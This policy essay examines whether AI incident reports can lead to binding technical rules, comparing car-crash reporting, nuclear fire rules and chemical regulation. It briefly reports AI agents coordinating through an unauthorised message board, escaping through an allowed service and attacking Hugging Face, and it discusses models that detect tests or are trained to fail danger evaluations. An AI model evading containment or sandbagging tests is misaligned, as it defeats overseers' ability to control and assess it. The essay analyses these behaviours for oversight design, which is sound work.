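In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety agency, ordered companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars or driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human watches the road. Carmakers were already sending the agency some reports of deaths and injuries. But according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, those reports arrived only every three months, did not identify cars with automation, and covered a death only if someone was already alleging a defect.

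NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) now requires a company to report a crash within five days if the system was on in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an air bag. For self-driving cars, companies must also report tow-aways within five days and many lesser crashes monthly. The fine can reach $27,874 per violation per day, so a report 36 days late could cost a carmaker more than the $1 million that California's SB 53 allows for a violation.

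NHTSA used its first four years of reports partly to improve its questions. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, although officials often didn't follow up for several days. Two companies sometimes reported the same crash, and the agency found the duplicates added little and occasionally caused confusion. The 2025 version ended most duplicate reports, as well as the monthly filings from companies with nothing to report. The agency expects 9,574 reports a year from about 110 companies and estimates preparing them will take 19,208 hours, down from 31,319. That is about 175 hours per company, or a month's work for one person.

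But after more than five years of reports, NHTSA still has no standard for how well an automated car must drive. The federal rulemaking agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office, lists such a standard at the earliest stage, with a request for public comments due in October 2026. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish it before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He wants tests objective enough for a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". If he succeeds, the standard will have taken seven and a half years from the first order. NHTSA (2026) has also asked for comments on a draft United Nations regulation for automated driving, so the American standard may draw on work done elsewhere.

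The agency has moved faster on rules that need no crash data. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) told Congress about plans to adapt its standards for lights, wipers, defrosters and gear selectors to cars without manual controls. In June it proposed to allow such cars to have no brake pedal, according to the law firm Crowell's alert *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Deciding how reliably a car must recognise a construction zone is much harder than seeing that a car with no driver doesn't need a pedal.

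Crash reports are better suited to finding faults in particular cars, which is the order's main purpose. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed, and it didn't have to wait for a national standard on such zones. To write a general standard, officials need to know how often things go wrong, and they can't learn this from the reports. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, notes that companies don't have to report how many cars they run or how far the cars travel.

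A company with 200 crashes in 100 million miles is safer than one with 50 crashes in 10 million, but it looks more dangerous if you only count crashes. Crash counts can also mislead because some cars send crash data to their makers automatically, while other makers may hear of a crash only if the owner complains.

The agency also proposed a voluntary programme in which companies would disclose more about their automated cars in return for possible exemptions from some standards. According to Crowell, a carmakers' association warned that the burden of reporting would probably outweigh the benefit for most applicants. The agency expected few companies to take part and withdrew the proposal in June 2026. The compulsory order remains in force, which supports the view that a regulator who wants data from a whole industry has to require it.

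### The rule that followed a candle

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around electric cables. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants*, the flame ignited the sealing material and the cables, and firefighters needed almost seven hours to put the fire out. The fire affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, and operators had to make emergency repairs to shut the reactor down safely. Investigators found that a backup system doesn't help if its cables burn along with those of the main system.

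The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then asked plants to compare their fire protection with new guidelines, so it had information about individual plants as well as an account of the accident. In November 1980, more than five and a half years after the fire, it issued a detailed rule called Appendix R. For example, if the cables of two redundant shutdown systems ran through the same area, a plant could separate them with a barrier that resisted fire for three hours. Alternatively, it could install fire detectors and automatic extinguishers and keep the cables more than 20 feet apart with nothing flammable in between.

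The rule was precise, but it didn't fit many of the plants. Boulden (2024) describes the problems from an industry consultant's point of view in *Insights From 44 Years Of NRC Fire Protection Inspections*. The rule's original text was nine pages long, and regulators and industry bodies have since written more than 19,000 pages on how to apply it. Some plants took nearly two decades to comply and spent much more than necessary.

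The rule caused trouble partly because it left out details that engineers needed. It did not specify which instruments a plant had to protect, and the commission supplied a minimum list only in 1984. Until then, a cautious plant could have rerouted cables for gauges it didn't need. By some estimates, the Salem plant in New Jersey installed more than five miles of fire-resistant wrap. In 1997, inspectors could not establish that the wrap met the required standard. The plant eventually chose a different way to shut down its reactors safely, and Boulden considers much, perhaps most, of the wrap a wasted effort.

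The reactors also differed in age and layout. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that most plants had difficulty meeting the rule without many exemptions. Facing South's *Federal watchdog faults nuke plant fire safety* (2008) counts more than 900, or almost nine for each of the 104 reactors then operating. The commission had no central database of these exemptions until GAO recommended one. Its staff had acknowledged in NRC (1999) that a plant with an exemption could be adequately safe but might still have a higher fire risk than it would under the rule. Each exemption may have been reasonable, but together they made it hard to tell how much protection the rule provided.

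In 2004, the commission began to offer an alternative version of the rule, under which a plant could analyse its own fire risks and concentrate its protection where a fire would do the most harm. The commission approved the first such programme in 2010 and has approved 26 more. But *Fire When Not Ready*, an article from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reported that about a third of operating reactors still met neither version. These included all three reactors at Browns Ferry, where the commission approved the plan for switching to the new version only in October 2015, 40 years after the fire.

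Still, Boulden finds that fire safety at American plants has improved significantly. He credits continued inspections, stable expectations and the technical standards the industry eventually agreed on. The first detailed rule was expensive and badly fitted, but it gave inspectors something to enforce while everyone learned.

An AI company can change who has access to its weights much faster than a nuclear plant can move its cables, so a mistaken rule would probably be easier to correct. There are also far fewer leading AI companies than there were reactors. If five developers each needed nine exemptions from a security rule, officials would have 45 to review, which is manageable if they keep a list and check what each company does instead of following the rule.

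### Thin filings about chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency collect information about chemicals and restrict dangerous ones. But before the agency could require a company to test a chemical, it generally had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that people were exposed to large amounts of it, which was often difficult without test results. Kwon and Casper describe a similar problem for regulators of AI models that companies use only internally.

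About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the agency began its reviews in 1979. By 2005, it had required tests for fewer than 200 of them, according to congressional auditors. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the agency 90 days in advance, but it had to send only the test results it already had. About 85% of these notices contained no health or safety test data. The law gave companies little reason to run tests, because they would have to hand over the results.

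Secrecy made the information less useful. About 95% of notices for new chemicals contained information the company claimed was confidential. The agency lacked the staff to challenge many of these claims, and the law stopped it from sharing confidential data even with state officials who regulated the same factories. Much other information did not reach the agency until it later offered an amnesty, under which companies submitted 11,000 studies.

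By 2005, the agency had used its main power over existing chemicals to restrict only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. One was asbestos. The agency spent ten years on that rule and drew on more than 100 studies before banning most uses in 1989. Despite this evidence, a federal court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to reduce the risk.

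In 2016, Congress removed that requirement and let the agency order tests without first showing that a chemical might be dangerous. Companies now have to justify most secrecy claims, and many expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. In March 2024, 35 years after its first attempt to ban asbestos, the agency banned chrysotile, the only kind that American companies were still known to import.

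SB 53 has some of the weaknesses of the old chemicals law. California can't demand the full risk assessments behind companies' summaries, and companies decide how thoroughly to test. An AI reporting law could copy two of the 2016 changes by letting the regulator order specific tests and setting an expiry date for secrecy claims. The claims could expire much sooner than ten years, because a training method valuable today may be common knowledge in two years.

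### What adverse event reports are good for

Governments have also collected reports about medicines, vaccines, aircraft and data breaches. In a 2025 paper, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues looked at 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems to learn how a government should collect reports of "adverse events" involving AI. These events include near misses as well as harm.

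Some of the clearest documented successes of reporting are corrections to a single product. In a project that began in 1998, academic researchers investigated reports of harm from medicines and found reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials had missed. Their findings led to warnings from the Food and Drug Administration and changes to drug labels. Cybersecurity officials have similarly warned thousands of organisations about particular weaknesses in their systems. A regulator can do these things without setting requirements for every drug or computer system.

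Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with mandatory reports of a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports of less severe ones. They would expand the list as the agency gained experience. They point out that California has amended its data breach law several times, for example to cover biometric data.

The starting list that Gailmard and colleagues suggest is broader than California's definition of a critical safety incident. It includes security breaches and malicious behaviour that emerges unexpectedly in a model, whether or not anyone gets hurt. It would therefore probably have covered what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face if it had applied to testing. But Gailmard and colleagues were writing about systems already in use, and the most serious incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing or training their models.

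They also acknowledge that, as with the car data, officials can't judge risk from a count of incidents unless they know how often people use a model and for what.

### The October 2026 practices

The US government has produced one detailed response to the incidents of 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is a joint document by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It came out in October and is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It sets out ten practices in five stages:

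- **Prepare:** build technical controls, and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check and secure the monitoring systems themselves.
- **Respond:** collect, keep and analyse evidence, and limit or shut down undesired activity.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work.
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly.

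The advice on preparation is fairly specific about methods. Companies should give agents only the access they need for a task, send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and restrict that traffic to a list of approved addresses "where possible". They should limit communication between agents to intended channels, assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, and give outsiders a way to report incidents.

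The advice is less specific about how much security is enough. Each company has to decide which access an agent needs and when an approved list is possible. It also has to devise its own scale for the severity of incidents, because the agencies leave severity scores to future work. Two companies could both say they follow the practices and still have very different security. All ten practices are also voluntary.

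The agencies say they built the practices on existing cybersecurity guidance, but several items closely match what had gone wrong over the summer, when OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and Hugging Face did not know whose agents were attacking it. The incidents probably influenced which parts of the older guidance the agencies emphasised and what they added. The agencies could publish about three months after Hugging Face announced the break-in because they had that guidance to work from and were not writing a binding rule.

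Suppose a rule required every hacking test to limit models to a list of approved internet addresses. This would probably have prevented the three break-ins that Anthropic found in July, because its models had open internet access by mistake. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents escaped through the one internal service they were allowed to use. A regulator who had read only Anthropic's reports might have thought that an approved list was sufficient.

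### No binding rule so far

No government appears to have used company reports to write a binding technical rule for frontier AI. China may have come closest in 2024, when it set minimum numbers of blocked keywords and test questions after about two years of filings. But it is unclear whether the filings influenced those numbers, which mostly concern forbidden content.

It is too early to call this a failure. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) says California has to decide at the start of implementation how to sort incident reports and how detailed safety frameworks should be. New York's new AI office can write rules, but the law it will enforce doesn't take effect until January 2027. If a rule responding to the July break-in took as long as the nuclear fire rule, it would arrive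 in early 2032.

### Who would do the work

The European AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also promote AI and oversee other parts of the AI Act. The unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people in July 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute has received about £66 million a year and employs more than 100 technical staff. It is probably the best equipped of these bodies to understand a company's test results, but it does research and testing and has no power to write binding rules.

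The American centre at NIST, then called the US AI Safety Institute, had a budget of $10 million in the 2024 fiscal year. Gailmard and colleagues compare this with the $4 billion that Amazon invested in Anthropic, 400 times as much. The centre has since changed its name twice, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The June House draft proposes $100 million a year, ten times the centre's 2024 budget. California sends its reports to an Office of Emergency Services that mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so the size of the whole office is a poor guide to how many people there can judge an AI incident.

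Governments need staff to write rules as well as staff to read reports. Suppose that a precise rule on one subject takes three specialists a year to write, including consultation, and as much work to revise every year because the technology changes. A regulator with rules on ten subjects would need 30 specialists permanently. If it had 36 staff, only six would be left to read reports, question companies and enforce the rules. It would do better to regulate two or three subjects well.

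### When more reports teach less

Extra reports can leave a regulator knowing less, because officials have limited time to study them. Suppose a narrow law produces 200 reports a year, ten of which reveal a serious problem. If officials have time to study all 200, they will find all ten problems. Now suppose a broader law produces 2,000 reports a year, 30 of which reveal a serious problem. If officials still have time for only 200 and pick them at random, they will find about three.

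They can avoid this if they can sort the reports quickly. If a rough first look put half of the serious cases among the 200 chosen for close study, they would catch 15, more than under the narrow law. In this example, the broader law is better as long as the first look catches more than a third of the serious cases. Standard forms help because a computer can then pick out every report in which an agent reached the internet. Rules against duplicates also help, as the car safety agency discovered.

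AI models can also read 2,000 reports far more cheaply than officials can. But a model that sorts reports by how closely they resemble past incidents may miss a new kind of problem, which is the kind a regulator most needs to find. The best models also come from the companies that file the reports. An agency that relied on such a model would be wise to have officials study a random sample of the reports it ranked as unimportant.

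A company can also comply with a reporting duty by sending a 400-page document with the important admission in an appendix. Regulators could make such admissions harder to miss by requiring a short first page that answers fixed questions, such as which safeguards failed and what has changed since the last report.

### Rules that expire before they start

The deeper objection to precise rules is that AI changes too quickly for them. Suppose a regulator needs 18 months from the first reports to write a rule requiring a particular safeguard. If the safeguard stays useful for only a year after those reports, the rule will be out of date six months before it takes effect. If it stays useful for ten years, the rule will be useful for eight and a half. The usefulness of a precise rule therefore depends on how quickly its subject changes, and some parts of AI change much more slowly than others.

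Tests of what a model can do go out of date quickly. A test that only the best model can pass this year may be easy for most models next year, and a new training method can make an old warning sign meaningless. Security changes more slowly. Computer scientists recommended in the 1970s that each user and program should have only the access it needs, and the October practices apply the same idea to AI agents. Attack methods have changed greatly since then, but companies still have to control who can copy valuable files.

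Even a security rule needs revision. The limit on access to weights in the earlier example did not cover AI agents' accounts until an intruder used one. A company could also evade the limit by storing a model in two halves. No single employee could then copy the full weights, but any two with access to different halves could do so together. A better rule would cover access to any substantial part of the weights, but officials might think of that only after reading how several companies store their models.

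Regulators can also plan for revision from the start. Gailmard and colleagues suggest expiry dates, compulsory reviews, and powers that let an agency update its requirements without a new law. The car-crash order works roughly like this. The current version lasts three years, and the agency has amended it three times since 2021. An expiry date forces the government to reconsider a rule, but it also lets opponents end a good rule by doing nothing. For a rule that prevents the theft of dangerous models, it seems safer to require a public review every year and keep the rule in force until the regulator replaces it.

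### Passing the test

With precise rules, companies also know exactly what they have to satisfy, which can be less than the regulator wanted. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that could detect an emissions test. The cars met a sensible legal limit on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road some of the American models emitted up to 40 times that limit.

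AI developers could do something similar, perhaps without intending to. If a law barred the release of any model that answered more than 30% of a published set of questions about biological weapons, a company could train its model to fail those questions while leaving most of the dangerous knowledge intact. Some models can also recognise tests and behave differently during them, even though nobody programmed them to. Regulators can keep some questions secret and change them often, but then a company cannot be sure in advance that it complies.

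Companies can also game rules about access or records, but an inspector has a better chance of catching them. She can try to copy the weights from an account that supposedly lacks permission, or compare the company's activity log with a second copy that the agents could not access. A model's score on a danger test is harder to check, because the inspector has to find out what the model would have done outside a test.

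Even on fast-changing subjects, a regulator can set precise rules about procedure and leave the choice of method to companies. A rule could require a company to test a new model for dangerous capabilities before using it internally, file every result within ten days, and get a named executive to sign the decision to proceed. Officials can check all three without knowing which test is best, and the company can adopt a better test without a change to the rule.
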